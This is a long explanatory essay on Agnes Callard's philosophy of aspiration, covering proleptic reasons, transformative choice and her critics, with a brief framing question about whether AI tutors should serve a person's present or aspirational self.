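# Aspiration and whether AI should serve the person someone is trying to become

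## What aspiration is

In everyday English an aspiration is any large hope, such as getting a promotion or a house by the sea. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, to mean a person's own work of coming to hold a new value that they so far grasp only in part. People trying to learn to love music, or to grow into a religious faith, are aspirants in this sense as long as they don't yet quite see what there is to love or to live by. The narrower sense comes from Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, who set it out in an essay, *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), and in the book *Aspiration* (2018). The idea now has practical importance because people take such projects to AI tutors, coaches and companions. Their designers have to decide whether these systems should serve the person as they are or the person they are trying to become,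 and it is hard to decide that well without knowing what sort of change is going on.

Callard describes two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade, and both do the listening. Brad would happily take the grade without ever learning what is good about music. Jane would refuse, because she also wants to come to appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate it yet, so she has to make herself sit through symphonies. She promises herself chocolate if she listens a bit longer, and she daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who understands what is going on. A person who already loved music would need none of these tricks. Jane also can't explain what she expects to get out of the class in a way that satisfies even herself.

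### What it takes to value something

To say exactly what Jane lacks, one needs an account of valuing. Callard takes hers from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who finds four components in it:

- a belief that the thing is good (cognitive);
- an emotional sensitivity to it (affective);
- a disposition to see it as a source of reasons to act (motivational);
- a tendency to experience all this as warranted (reflexive).

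Scheffler applies the last component only to the feelings, which the valuer takes to be deserved. Callard extends it to the belief and the motivation, which suits a case like Jane's because her doubts about herself go well beyond her feelings.

Valuing something takes more than believing it is good. Most people believe that opera and public transport are good, but few arrange their lives around either. Callard's mother loves opera, which would explain an expensive trip to Bayreuth to hear it. Callard merely believes that opera is valuable, so her friends would be mystified if she took the same trip. Caring about something and acting on it isn't enough either, because a person can do both while thinking badly of it and wishing they didn't care. Belief, feeling and action also have to inform one another. Someone who values a painting understands why it is good partly through the pleasure they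 take in its composition. Attitudes connected in this way reveal a good deal about who a person is, which is why people can disown a stray desire far more easily than a value.

Jane has the belief, more or less, though she holds much of it on trust. She has little of the feeling. Music gives her some reason to act, since she did enrol, but not enough to keep her in her seat without the chocolate. Her reflexive attitude is the odd one. She does pass judgement on her own responses to music, and her judgement is that they fall short. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, describes an aspirant as someone aware of a defect in her appreciation who feels the need to improve it. (A proleptic reason is Callard's term for a reason that appeals to the person now but stands in for a fuller reason they expect to grasp later.)

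*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024), a long critique of Callard's book, objects that her student respects music without wanting it. On Wolfson's reading, guilt about her own shortcomings drives the student, and the object could just as well be stamp collecting or snail racing. Wolfson would rather imagine a student who once heard a piece that absorbed her, or both baffled and intrigued her, and who went looking for more. That is probably closer to how most people end up in a music class. The definition of aspiration includes this student too, because a partial grasp of a value can include some of the pleasure. It excludes a student who has all four components in full at the start, since she has nothing left to acquire.

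### Changing oneself

Callard locates aspiration using two independent distinctions. The first separates changes in what a person values from other changes, such as a new haircut or a new citizenship. The second separates changes a person makes from changes she merely undergoes. A woman who has her hair cut because she thinks it will look better makes a change, but she merely undergoes one if her friends cut it as a prank while she sleeps. Callard takes the criterion for this second distinction from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a person makes a change herself if she changes because she sees a reason to be in the changed condition. A man who gives up meat because he thinks eating it is wrong meets this criterion, and a man who stops because he can no longer buy any does not. Callard leaves open some harder cases, such as taking up exercise under peer pressure or going off meat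 through growing distaste, where it isn't obvious whether the person is responding to a reason.

Aspiration is a change that a person makes in their own values. This description also fits self-cultivation, which means changing oneself to serve a value one already holds. Callard spends most of her effort distinguishing the two, using two episodes from her own life.

She was a vegetarian when she visited her extended family in Hungary, where the cooking always involved meat. She came to think that each time she refused it, she broke her commitment to being a good guest, so she decided to eat what her relatives had prepared. She also thought a good guest enjoys what her hosts offer, so she set out to change her feelings towards meat as well as her habits. These changes were real and deliberate, but they followed from hospitality, which she already valued in all four of Scheffler's ways.

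Her path into classics went differently. As a college senior about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She saw enough good in a classicist's life to want to learn more, but she would have thought it hubris to say she had "decided" to become one. She translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and Plato, and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She later moved to philosophy, but in the better moments of what she calls a brief and doomed career in classics, she began to see what the work was for. She felt grateful to generations of scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and then responsible for keeping the texts available to people after her.

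In Hungary, then, Callard set out to change her tastes to serve a value she already held. At Berkeley she studied classics in order to come to care about classics, and she was willing to let older interests give way to it. A self-cultivator can say beforehand exactly what she stands to gain, because she already holds the value that the change will serve, but an aspirant can't. Bill, another of Callard's examples, buys a symphony subscription with money he could spend on things he already cares about, and he listens to a piece every night before bed. He could correctly say that he is after the intrinsic value of music, not relaxation or social polish, but the words would sound hollow because he doesn't yet appreciate that value.

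A critic can reply that Callard must have had some appreciation of classics at the start, and that this explains her studies in the same way that hospitality explains the meat. Callard first answers with a metaphor: the aspirant stands on her early appreciation as one stands on the mud of a swamp, while the self-cultivator has firm ground from the start. She concedes that a stubborn critic will want more, so she points to undergraduates. Many students arrive at university without having heard of philosophy and leave caring about it. They didn't know what was on offer, so they can't be like shoppers who leave with the milk they came for. They do the work and insist on finding its meaning for themselves, so they can't be like small children whom adults shape without their understanding. This is a good argument that people already recognise a third possibility. It doesn't show how common aspiration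 is, and Callard says she isn't trying to settle that.

Katsafanas doubts, for a different reason, that a partial grasp of one's goal can mark out a special kind of activity. People seldom understand their goals completely, even in a quarrel with a friend. Wolfson similarly points out that someone who orders liver and onions without ever having eaten liver doesn't really know what they are ordering. Both are right that this kind of ignorance is common. But the diner may order the liver out of a settled taste for new dishes, a taste they know well, and be ignorant only about the food. An aspirant doesn't fully understand the value she is acting for, and she acts partly to understand it better. One can accept the description of Jane without accepting that it requires a new theory of reasons.

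### What aspiration resembles

Ambition is easy to mistake for aspiration, because an ambitious person may work just as hard and change just as much in the world. *Are you ambitious or aspiring?*, an essay in the Pathless Path newsletter, quotes the book's definition of an ambitious person as someone who pursues a success whose value they can fully grasp before they achieve it. Wealth, power and fame attract ambitious people because they can fully appreciate these things without having them. Brad is ambitious in a small way. Ambition and aspiration can also mix. For example, someone may compete fiercely for a place at a conservatory to get closer to something in music that they don't yet understand.

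Callard also holds that people count someone as aspiring only if they think the goal is in fact good, a condition other philosophers dispute. In Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, she says she reached this conclusion after trying to write the story of someone who aspires to become a gangster and finding that every version read equally well as a story about ambition. The abstract of *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, gives the reason that nobody can learn a value that isn't there. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, worries that this moralises the notion of a good. Her example is the rock group Motörhead, whose singer wanted them to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. They could work at that for years, and there might be a real good in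 it that outsiders struggle to put into words. Wolfson goes further and sees no obstacle to treating even the gangster's code of silence as a value. We can recognise aspiration without settling whether the goal is good, since the aspiring musician and the aspiring gangster might learn in much the same way. A helper can't leave that question open as easily, because it makes little sense to help someone look for a value while being sure there is none to find.

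Aspiration is similar to trying something out, but they differ in how a person treats their own taste. Someone who samples a new flavour of ice cream takes their taste as given and judges the flavour by it. If they dislike it, they have learned something about the flavour. Callard did something closer to the reverse at Berkeley, where she set out to come to like classics. When the work was a slog, she took that as a sign that she had further to go. An aspirant can't interpret dislike this way for ever. Wolfson reasonably allows that someone may give music a proper try, find that it isn't for her and stop, and still have been an aspirant.

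People also drift into new tastes. Thomason describes someone who gets up early to exercise because no other hour is free, then starts waking early on other days, gets a head start on work, and one day hears a colleague call her a morning person. She has perhaps gained a new value, and may even have noticed its good side, but she never set out to acquire it. Callard's remarks about how much awareness aspiration takes seem to conflict. In the interview with Cowen, she says that people can't aspire to something without knowing that they aspire to it. Yet Thomason quotes a passage from Callard's book in which people find that for a while now they have been aspiring to be "more loving and less spiteful" in some relationship. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that aspiration needs effort with some sense of direction, but no moment of decision. Even so, people can find it hard to tell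 whether they are aspiring or drifting. Thomason's would-be yoga lover can't always tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself that she does, and her friends may be no better able to tell.

Aspiration requires direction as well as effort. In Callard's view, someone who drops classics for music and then music for romance is drifting, and someone who wants to "find herself" with no idea what sort of self she is looking for is flailing. Callard makes an exception for undergraduates, who may change course several times within a single education, because a university introduces them to many kinds of value before they know which one they are after.

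Failing to live up to a value one already holds also differs from aspiration. In 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, the interviewer imagines wanting to be someone who springs out of bed for morning prayer, which he knows is right but can't get himself to do. Philosophers call this failure to act on a value one already has weakness of will. Sometimes the obstacle is other people. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens, gave way to his parents' disapproval, and finally left Wall Street for clown school. The philosopher Jean Hampton had told the story to illustrate how people author themselves. Callard is struck by how little the man had to learn, since he had always known what he wanted and only had to claim it.

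### Hard cases

Suppose a woman joins a gym for her health. She hopes to gain an inclination to exercise that she doesn't have today, which would make her a somewhat different person. Callard counts this as self-cultivation, because the woman already cares about her health and knows what exercise will do for it. Katsafanas gives an example that is harder to classify. Katsafanas hated running but liked being outdoors, having a clear head and facing a challenge, and deliberately set out to enjoy the running itself. It worked, and Katsafanas also discovered new pleasures, such as a sense of control over fatigue. Katsafanas takes this to show that ordinary reasons, shifting and multiplying over time, can explain how someone comes to love a thing for its own sake. The goal of loving running itself, and not only its benefits, sounds like aspiration, but the initial reasons all came from things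 Katsafanas already valued, which sounds like self-cultivation. The self-cultivation probably turned into aspiration gradually, at no identifiable point.

Students can go through the same medical training and change in quite different ways. A student who enrols because doctors have stable careers isn't aspiring, even if she graduates with values she never expected to have, because she already understood the value of a stable career when she applied. Another student enrols because she senses something worthwhile in the practice of medicine that she can't yet describe, and Callard would call her an aspirant. Wolfson is less sure. Most young adults have looked after a sick friend or put a plaster on a sibling's knee, so they already know something about caring for people and may lack medical knowledge rather than a value. That seems right about some students, so the degree alone doesn't show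 who is aspiring. Wolfson also mentions the student who arrives wanting to help people and, after seeing how much some doctors earn, becomes a specialist who cares more about money. Her values have changed too, but the change happened to her, and she would hardly call it an achievement.

Becoming more patient can be either self-cultivation or aspiration. Imagine a father who loves his children and sees that his temper frightens them. He wants to be patient for their sake. His project is self-cultivation, because he already cares about everything his temper damages, so he can say exactly what would be better if he were patient. Now imagine a woman who has always regarded patience as a polite name for slowness. Her life runs smoothly enough, but she has begun to suspect that a colleague who listens to people without hurrying them notices and enjoys something she misses. She is an aspirant,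 because she wants to become patient to find out what is good about it and can't say much more than that.

The father and the woman may look identical from the outside, since both count to ten and hold back the same remarks. The question that separated Brad from Jane also separates them. A review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine mentions drugs that reduce a craving for alcohol or cigarettes, which people can take to change their desires for the sake of something they already want. If a similar pill took away irritation and did nothing else, the father would have most of what he wanted. The woman would be calmer but would understand no more of what her colleague sees. People can also change. After some months, the father may discover that he has begun to enjoy long, pointless conversations with a four-year-old, and that he now wants to be patient for a reason he couldn't have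 given at the start.

### The helper's difficulty

It helps to have names for the two ends of such a change. The present self is the person with the values, tastes and wishes they have now. The aspirational self is the person they are trying to become, as they now conceive of it. (Career researchers sometimes use the phrase in another way. Cunningham and Obodaru, in *No laughing matter*, a study based on interviews with 50 female comedians, mean by it a possible self that seems both highly desirable and highly improbable. A comedian might picture that self in complete detail, and her only problem would be the odds, so their usage is nearer to ambition.)

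On Callard's account, an aspirant looks up to the self she is trying to create and tries to understand her. That later self doesn't exist yet, but it supplies the standard by which the aspirant's current desires and efforts succeed or fail. Many other philosophers who write about changing oneself give this authority to the present self, which approves of some way of being, or commits to it, and the later self has to measure up. Callard still holds that the aspirant's current desires and efforts do all the causing, and that the later self has no effect on the present.

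Aspirants are harder to help than people who already know what they want. A friend of the banker could have asked him what he wanted, believed the answer and helped him pack. Jane can't answer that question nearly as well, since aspirants, as Callard points out, turn to other people partly for help in grasping what they want. This evening she wants chocolate and an early night. She also hopes to become a music lover, whom she pictures making a dramatic entrance into a concert hall, but she doesn't yet know what loving music is like, so some of her picture is bound to be wrong. Only a Jane who had come to love music could say what she was really after, and that Jane doesn't exist yet and never will if the class goes badly.

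## How a person can act for a value they do not yet hold

Suppose a friend asks Jane, halfway through a long symphony, why she is listening to it. If she says that music is worth loving for its own sake, she claims more appreciation than she has. If she says that she wants a good grade, she makes herself sound like Brad. Most philosophers who study action hold that acting rationally means acting for a reason, so they would expect Jane to have a better answer than either of these. The difficulty comes from three claims that all look harmless:

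1. A person acts rationally only if she acts for a reason she has, which requires some grasp of why the thing is worth doing.
2. An aspirant makes her efforts for the sake of the value she is trying to acquire. If she made them for some other value, she would be a self-cultivator.
3. She doesn't yet grasp that value, or she wouldn't need to make the efforts.

Together these claims imply that an aspirant can't be acting rationally for the value she is after. Either she has no good reason for what she does, or she is serving some older value, such as her pride or her grade average, and only looks like an aspirant. To avoid both conclusions, Callard loosens the first claim so that a person can act on a reason she only partly has. Her critics mostly think the third claim exaggerates how little an aspirant knows.

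Callard also puts the problem in terms of desire, in a passage Katsafanas quotes. Jane has a faint desire to listen to music. That might explain why she leaves the radio on, but not why she works to strengthen the desire. Similarly, a slight appetite gives someone a reason to eat a biscuit, but no reason to try to increase her appetite. Callard concludes that Jane's present desire, by itself, can explain only her attempts to satisfy it, so something else has to explain her attempts to strengthen it.

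### Reasons and existing motives

The British philosopher Bernard Williams sharpened this kind of puzzle long before Callard wrote about it. In his 1979 paper "Internal and External Reasons", he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motives. Philosophers call this view internalism about reasons. Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as motives, as well as desires, and he allowed deliberation to include vividly imagining what an option would be like.

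Williams's best-known example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that its military tradition gives him a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about army life. On Williams's view, if nothing Owen cares about would lead him to enlist, however long and well he thought about it, then he has no reason to enlist, and his relatives are only pressuring him when they say he does.

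Aspirants are harder for an internalist to explain than Owen is. Callard imagines two women, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that, but Anne aspires to appreciate music more, so Callard says that Anne has a reason to take a music class and Sue doesn't. Callard thinks an internalist can't trace this reason back to Anne's present motives, because either those motives don't lead to the full value of music or they lead there by a route that isn't rational. Anne can't grasp what music lovers find in music just by imagining it, since if she could, she wouldn't need the class. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard therefore concludes that an aspirant's reasons aren't internal, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has.

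Wolfson answers that Callard has already named a difference in motive between the two women. Anne is dissatisfied with how much she likes music and Sue isn't, and dissatisfaction is a motive like any other. It might come from curiosity about music or from wounded vanity, and an internalist can accept either. Wolfson seems right that this gives Anne an ordinary reason to enrol. But Callard also wants to show that Anne acts for the value of music itself, and her dissatisfaction alone can't establish that, because she would also be dissatisfied if her motive were vanity.

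One could also give up internalism, but most of the puzzle would remain. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay, 2009) argues that everyone has misread Williams's paper, and that its argument is remarkably weak on the usual readings. If Williams was wrong, the value of music might give everybody a reason to learn to love it, whatever they care about now. But Brad and Sue would then have that reason too, and it would still be unclear what Jane is responding to when she pinches herself to stay awake.

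### Choosing to become someone else

Two other philosophers had already written about changes this large, and both focused on the moment of choice. In *Big Decisions* (2017), first published in 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares rational decision theory with Newtonian physics. Newton's laws hold for medium-sized objects, but physicists need different laws for atoms and outer space. She suggests that decision theory likewise fits only ordinary, medium-sized decisions.

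Ullmann-Margalit calls making a very large decision "opting". A person opts when they knowingly make a choice that will change who they are and that they can't take back, such as emigrating or having a child. *Opting*, her short German summary from the mid-1980s, contrasts this with converting and drifting. Someone who converts adopts new convictions, often suddenly, while someone who drifts carries on with daily life in small steps and only later notices that the steps have led somewhere new.

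Opting is awkward for decision theorists because the person wants different things before and after the choice. A stock example is someone who dreads the boring life that parents lead, has a child, and settles happily into exactly that life. To use invented numbers, suppose they rate their evenings out at 8 out of 10 and a parent's routine at 4 beforehand, then 3 and 9 afterwards. By the first set of scores they should stay childless, and by the second they should have the child. Averaging the two sets doesn't solve the problem, because it requires deciding how much each should count, which was the original question.

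Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can rationally decide what sort of person to be. Ben-Menahem, a philosopher who writes about radical changes of mind, discusses Ullmann-Margalit's essay alongside "Picking and Choosing", which Ullmann-Margalit wrote earlier with Sidney Morgenbesser. People pick when they have no reason to prefer one option, as when they take one of two identical tins from a shelf. It would be unsettling if they had to decide what sort of person to be in the same way.

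The philosopher L. A. Paul finds a gap at an earlier stage of the calculation. The textbook method is to take each outcome an option might have, multiply its value by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. If having a child goes well with probability p, the total for having one is

p × (value if it goes well) + (1 − p) × (value if it goes badly).

A prospective parent might get a fair estimate of p from surveys. Paul argues that they can't fill in the values, because these depend on what being a parent is like for them, which they can find out only by becoming one. Having a child may also change what they care about. Paul calls an experience that does both of these things transformative. She argues that people may have no satisfactory reasons for such choices, at least under common assumptions, including some from standard decision theory (Oxford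 University Press blog, 2021). She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become in it.

Chang points out in *Transformative Choices* that in Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's cases, something that happens after the choice, such as an experience, transforms the person. She argues that such cases raise no difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice, and she is more interested in choices that change a person through the very act of choosing. A defender of the standard theory could add that people constantly estimate the value of things they haven't tried by asking those who have. These estimates may be poor, but they still give people some basis for choosing.

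### From one choice to a long process

As the review in The Philosophers' Magazine notes, Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both assume that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change unfolds by itself. Callard drops this assumption. She thinks that large transformations can be rational, but that their rationality does not lie in a single decision.

People rarely go straight from complete indifference to trying for a baby. They first watch other people's children, babysit, read, daydream, and talk to new parents and to their own parents. As Thomason describes Callard's view, even the moment when a couple says "let's go for it" is part of a much longer process that may include many false starts. Callard says that by the time a woman makes that decision, a mother's preferences aren't foreign to her, though they aren't fully hers. She tries to choose as she would if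 she could wait until she knew from experience what motherhood is like. She can do this only imperfectly, and Callard regards the imperfection as a mark of a distinctive kind of rationality.

The change of focus makes the puzzle less difficult. A person can move gradually from one set of values to another if each step needs only slightly more understanding than the last one gave. But one can still ask what reason Jane has for the next step, or how anybody takes the first. Callard accepts that the first step usually isn't the aspirant's own. Other people educate us about marriage or university long before we have to choose, so aspiration begins before the aspirant can control it.

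Wolfson thinks the process fits some of Callard's cases much better than others. Babysitting differs from parenthood because the babysitter goes home at the end of the evening. Many parents also report that meeting their newborn changed them at once, which doesn't sound like the last in a series of small steps. Someone learning to like music can stop at any point with little consequence beyond a mark on her transcript, and she may end up much the same person with a stronger interest. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Callard's account of music, languages and classics. It does suggest that becoming a parent can involve both a long preparation and a real leap, so Paul's question about the leap remains even for someone who has babysat for years.

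Thomason agrees with Callard about decisions but wonders how many changes of value are as deliberate as Callard's examples. Academics plan their lives more reflectively than most people, so they may overestimate how often others change on purpose. This affects how widely the solution applies more than it affects the puzzle itself. Even if only a minority of new values came from aspiration, one would still want to know whether the people who acquired them that way acted rationally.

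### The two faces of a proleptic reason

Callard's answer to the puzzle is that aspirants act on proleptic reasons ("prolepsis" means anticipation). She says such a reason has two faces. The proximate face is something that appeals to the aspirant as she is now, such as a good grade, a teacher's approval or the chocolate. The distal face is the value as the person she is trying to become would appreciate it. In Jane's case, that is whatever music lovers love in music.

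Callard concludes that Jane has one reason, which combines her incomplete appreciation of music with her wish for a good grade, and that it is double because Jane herself is in transition. This differs from having two separate reasons, as when somebody walks to the shop for milk and also for the exercise. Callard argues, in a passage Katsafanas quotes at length, that a woman who fully appreciated the value of music and also wanted a good grade would be a music lover who had for some odd reason enrolled in a beginners' class. Jane doesn't yet appreciate music that fully, but if she cared only about the grade, she would be like Brad.

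Suppose the teacher offers Jane the top grade now if she will drop the rest of the course. If the grade were a separate reason for taking the course, this offer would satisfy it completely, and she could look for music somewhere else. But Jane wanted the grade to keep herself listening. It attracts her in the ordinary way, but she uses it because she hopes to appreciate music, and she would drop it if it stopped helping. That is one way to make sense of Callard's claim without supposing that a value Jane can't yet see somehow influences her from the future.

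Callard distinguishes acting on a proleptic reason from pretending. Thomason's would-be yoga lover might act as if she felt refreshed, and in time she may really feel that way. Callard would say that she can pretend without trying to appreciate yoga, though aspirants sometimes use pretence as a method. An aspirant also knows that her present idea of the good is slightly wrong, and hopes to get more out of the activity than she can now imagine.

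Callard tends to describe this hope in terms of ignorance. An undergraduate may say that she is studying chemistry to understand the structure of matter, but according to Callard she has little in mind except a picture of a construction toy labelled "molecule". Wolfson replies that chemists use ball-and-stick models, which look much like construction toys. The student's picture is crude, but it is the right sort, and she can improve on it. Whether she needs a special kind of reason depends a great deal on whether one describes her as ignorant or as partly informed.

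### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Katsafanas doesn't dispute that people try to acquire new values, but thinks philosophers can explain this with the reasons they already recognise. For example, Katsafanas had enough reason to run at the start and more than enough once training had made it almost effortless, so the running was rational at every moment.

Katsafanas grants that a desire taken in isolation can't explain why someone would deepen it, but asks why anyone would try to explain months or years of activity that way. Even a person eating a salad may want something crunchy, filling and healthy, and philosophers have no agreed way of counting how many desires that is. Callard's search for the single reason on which a medical student acts seems just as artificial to Katsafanas. The student goes to lectures, talks to colleagues and gives injections, and explaining why she gives a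 particular injection to a particular patient involves much more than her wish to become a doctor.

This explains very well why it made sense to go running on any particular day, but less well why those days belonged to one project. The woman in Thomason's example who drifted into being a morning person also had sufficient reason to get up each day, and her reasons also multiplied. Katsafanas, unlike her, set out to enjoy running itself. Adding this aim to the list of ordinary desires doesn't explain why it was sensible. If enjoying running was only a way to make the fresh air and clear head easier to get, then Katsafanas was self-cultivating, which Callard can explain without proleptic reasons. If Katsafanas also suspected that devoted runners had found something further, the aim referred to a good that Katsafanas couldn't yet describe, and a smaller version of the puzzle returns.

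Katsafanas's next objection is more damaging. Callard infers that aspirants need a special two-faced reason because their reasons don't simply add up, but reasons fail to add up in many familiar cases. A skilled athlete wants to win and also looks for opponents who might beat him. Tying his shoelaces together would make the game difficult, and playing against children would let him win, but he wants neither. His two wishes shape each other and give him a single reason to look for a strong but beatable opponent, and nobody thinks this calls for a new theory. Katsafanas makes the same point about the masochist, whose desires for pain and pleasure aren't separate.

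So Callard can't rely only on the fact that Jane's reasons don't add up. She could answer that the athlete understands both of his ingredients, since he knows what it is like to win and to be tested, whereas Jane is missing one of hers. That difference is real, but her argument then depends entirely on how much Jane is missing.

Katsafanas's last objection is that how much a person must understand to count as knowing her goal depends on how demanding a standard we set. A man who campaigns against immigration to defend his country's standing, as he sees it, acts intentionally and for reasons, even if observers also see fear and economic anxiety among his motives. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work shapes much of this debate, held that people act intentionally when they can answer the question "why?" in a certain way, and Katsafanas notes that on her account a rudimentary answer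 is enough. Jane can give such an answer. She can say that music seems valuable to her, that she can't yet explain why, and that she would like to be able to. She can also point to people she respects who love it.

In March 2021, Callard published a "Response to Critics" (University of Chicago CV, 2025) in a journal symposium on her book, alongside Katsafanas's review and Paul's *Aspiring to be rational* (2021). Her book gives her one reply to Katsafanas. She can agree that Jane has an answer to "why?" but insist that Jane finds it inadequate. The campaigner and the athlete are satisfied with their accounts of themselves, while Jane is trying to replace hers, so her condition differs from the ignorance of our own motives that we all live with.

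### Desire and the partly known

Wolfson criticizes the same weak point for a different reason. Callard says that an aspirant partly grasps the value, but Wolfson thinks this partial grasp disappears from Callard's analysis of the aspirant's reasons. The analysis leaves Jane with a proximate reason that she has in full and a distal reason that she doesn't have at all. As Wolfson reads Callard, a proleptic reason is a placeholder that Jane expects to fill later, whereas a partial grasp is something she has now, like a half-learned tune. On this reading, Callard created the problem herself by treating partial knowledge as no knowledge.

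Wolfson turns to Plato for a better model. In the *Symposium*, Socrates reports what the priestess Diotima taught him about Eros, or love. The gods don't seek wisdom because they already have it, and the wholly ignorant don't seek it because they don't know they lack it. Those who love wisdom fall in between, as does Eros. A lover in this sense has come across something and wants more of it. Wolfson thinks Callard's aspirants look puzzling because they lack this desire. Callard presents Alcibiades, a young politician in the same dialogue, as an aspirant. He feels ashamed of his life whenever Socrates speaks, but Wolfson finds little sign that he desires philosophy.

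If we grant that Jane has some real desire, she can easily explain herself. She might say that music appeals to her even though she is new to it, or that other people obviously get more out of it than she does. When her enthusiasm fails, she can try to recall what drew her in before she reaches for the chocolate. Someone who has enjoyed playing on a beginners' slope can sign up for skiing lessons for much the same reasons, and nobody finds that paradoxical.

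Wolfson also insists that such interest comes to people from outside. Paul Pena, a blind American blues singer, came across the music of Tuva, in southern Siberia, and was so taken with it that he taught himself throat singing and the Tuvan language, and eventually travelled there. He didn't become interested by first concluding that throat singing was valuable. Wolfson suspects that philosophers would do better to ask whether there is anything rational in being open to such encounters. Callard partly agrees, since she too says that aspiration begins before the aspirant takes charge of it, but she pays much less attention to these beginnings than to what follows.

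Callard and Wolfson also disagree about what an aspirant attends to. Callard holds that a would-be music lover has to divide her attention between the music and checking whether she is listening properly. She also holds that aspiring doctors, who don't yet know what medicine involves, can pursue its value only by learning about it. Wolfson thinks that a medical student may simply want to help sick people and take the course because she has to learn how. Callard counts making a friend as aspiration too, and there Wolfson's objection is very persuasive. Someone making a friend may never think about values at all, and if she kept monitoring how well she was coming to value her new friend, she would be poor company.

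Wolfson also draws on the classicist Myles Burnyeat, whose work Callard's book doesn't discuss. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, asks how a person could become just by doing just things, as Aristotle says people do. He answers using Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". A child first hears from her parents that it is just to share her belongings. She takes this on trust and shares. With practice she comes to enjoy sharing as the just thing to do, and only then has she really learned for herself *that* it is just. She may still not know why, but she will come to understand "the because" if she later acquires practical wisdom. On Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, practice is a way of coming to know a value, and learning to enjoy something isn't sharply separate from learning that it is enjoyable.

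This fits Jane well, since it gives her something to know at every stage. It helps Wolfson less than one might expect. Burnyeat's learner begins by taking someone's word that an act is good, and may do the right thing for some time before she enjoys it. Hampson (2022), in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, argues that learners don't have to start from virtuous motives, because the practice itself lets them discover something and can transform their motives. Such a learner could begin by acting for the chocolate. Aristotle also admits that brave acts are often painful even for brave people, so he can't have thought that pleasure would motivate a learner at every step. Callard has since written on Aristotle's theory of habituation, in a 2022 chapter listed on her University of Chicago CV.

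### If the critics are right

The critics' case is strongest against the idea that aspirants act in total ignorance. An aspirant who knew nothing of her goal could hardly tell a step towards it from a step away. Wolfson imagines a tired city-dweller who decides to give everything up to run a farm, with romantic ideas about farming but no knowledge of it. It is doubtful whether this person even wants to run a farm, let alone whether they are rational to try. Callard herself says that aspiration without some grip on the value turns into flailing. Her account therefore requires a partial grasp of the value, as her critics' accounts do, and if Jane has that grasp, her reason starts to look like an ordinary reason to learn. This also weakens the case against Williams, because an internalist can begin from Jane's curiosity, which will support more demanding steps as it grows.

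The proleptic reason may still be worth keeping as a description of how some ordinary reasons work. Wolfson allows that the student may know her present reason is a stopgap and may want to reach the point where a fuller one would move her. When the athlete gets a close match and wins it, he has what he asked for. But suppose Jane makes the dramatic entrance into the concert hall that she pictured, and everybody admires her, but the music still leaves her cold. She would say that she has failed. Even her best description of her goal doesn't settle whether she has reached it, and she knows this while she is pursuing it. One can accept all of this without believing in a new kind of reason, and neither Katsafanas nor Wolfson gives any ground for rejecting these points.

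Callard's shift from choices to processes also holds up, and Katsafanas praises the book for it. The shift affects when it makes sense to criticize an aspirant. Callard compares the early stages of aspiration to a wish or a hope, which people seldom call irrational. Later, she says, it becomes fair to tell the aspirant to try harder, or to give up because it isn't working. Wolfson thinks that by then the aspirant's desire will have grown strong enough for an internalist to explain why the criticism applies. Callard and Wolfson disagree about the theory, but both accept that the standards for judging an aspirant become stricter over time.

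The cold starter remains a hard case. She believes that music is valuable, takes almost no pleasure in it, and enrols anyway. Wolfson attributes her efforts to guilt and wouldn't much mind if they turned out to be irrational, although she might eventually come to really care, and carrying on would then be rational. This seems too harsh, because people she trusts spend their evenings absorbed in music, which is fair evidence that she is missing out. That is an ordinary reason to try, and Katsafanas mentions it among the things Jane could say for herself. Someone trying to appreciate a thing that nobody else values would lack this reason and have only their own inkling to go on. Katsafanas observes that Callard doesn't seem to consider this case.

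Even good evidence from other people has limits. Wolfson has taken up projects out of a sense that one ought to care about them, and has sometimes realised partway through that the caring was not there. Someone else might have been just as bored at the same stage and come to love the project a year later. Neither Callard nor her critics offer a test for telling these two people apart while both are still bored.

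## What teachers, mentors and partners do for a person who is changing

Someone who gets bored halfway through a music course can't tell from the boredom alone whether to stop or keep listening. A teacher who has watched many students reach that stage may have a better idea. Callard thinks aspirants never feel sure they have understood the value they are after, so they look for such people. An aspirant is critical of herself and vulnerable to other people's judgments of her progress, but she hopes eventually not to need them.

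Ambitious people need help too, but only to reach a goal they already understand, according to a passage of Callard's book that Wolfson quotes. Brad might borrow a friend's notes on a symphony to get his grade, while Jane might ask the same friend what there is to hear in it.

### Why a mentor can't do the work

If the teacher can see the value and the student can't, letting the teacher take charge may seem simplest. Callard calls this the parental model of education and illustrates it with an argument from the philosopher Harry Brighouse. He argues that adults who make children sit in school all day have already accepted that they know better than the children what should happen to them. Young children don't need to know what their education is for. They go along with it partly because they have to and partly because they trust their teachers, enjoy some of the lessons and like the rewards.

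Callard thinks this model suits small children but is disrespectful to university students. She may know more than her students about what makes a life go well in general, but she says she has no authority to think through the meaning of their lives for them.

Aspiration also has to be the student's own work, so a mentor can't do it for her by implanting a value. If a teacher could install a love of Bach overnight, the student would love Bach without having aspired to. Callard's book also contains the stronger claim that one person can't make another virtuous. This is plausible for ordinary teaching. A teacher can tell a student that her pleasure in a fugue is warranted, but the student has to come to see it that way. Perhaps a drug could make her see it that way, though, so the weaker claim that aspiration must be her own work seems safer.

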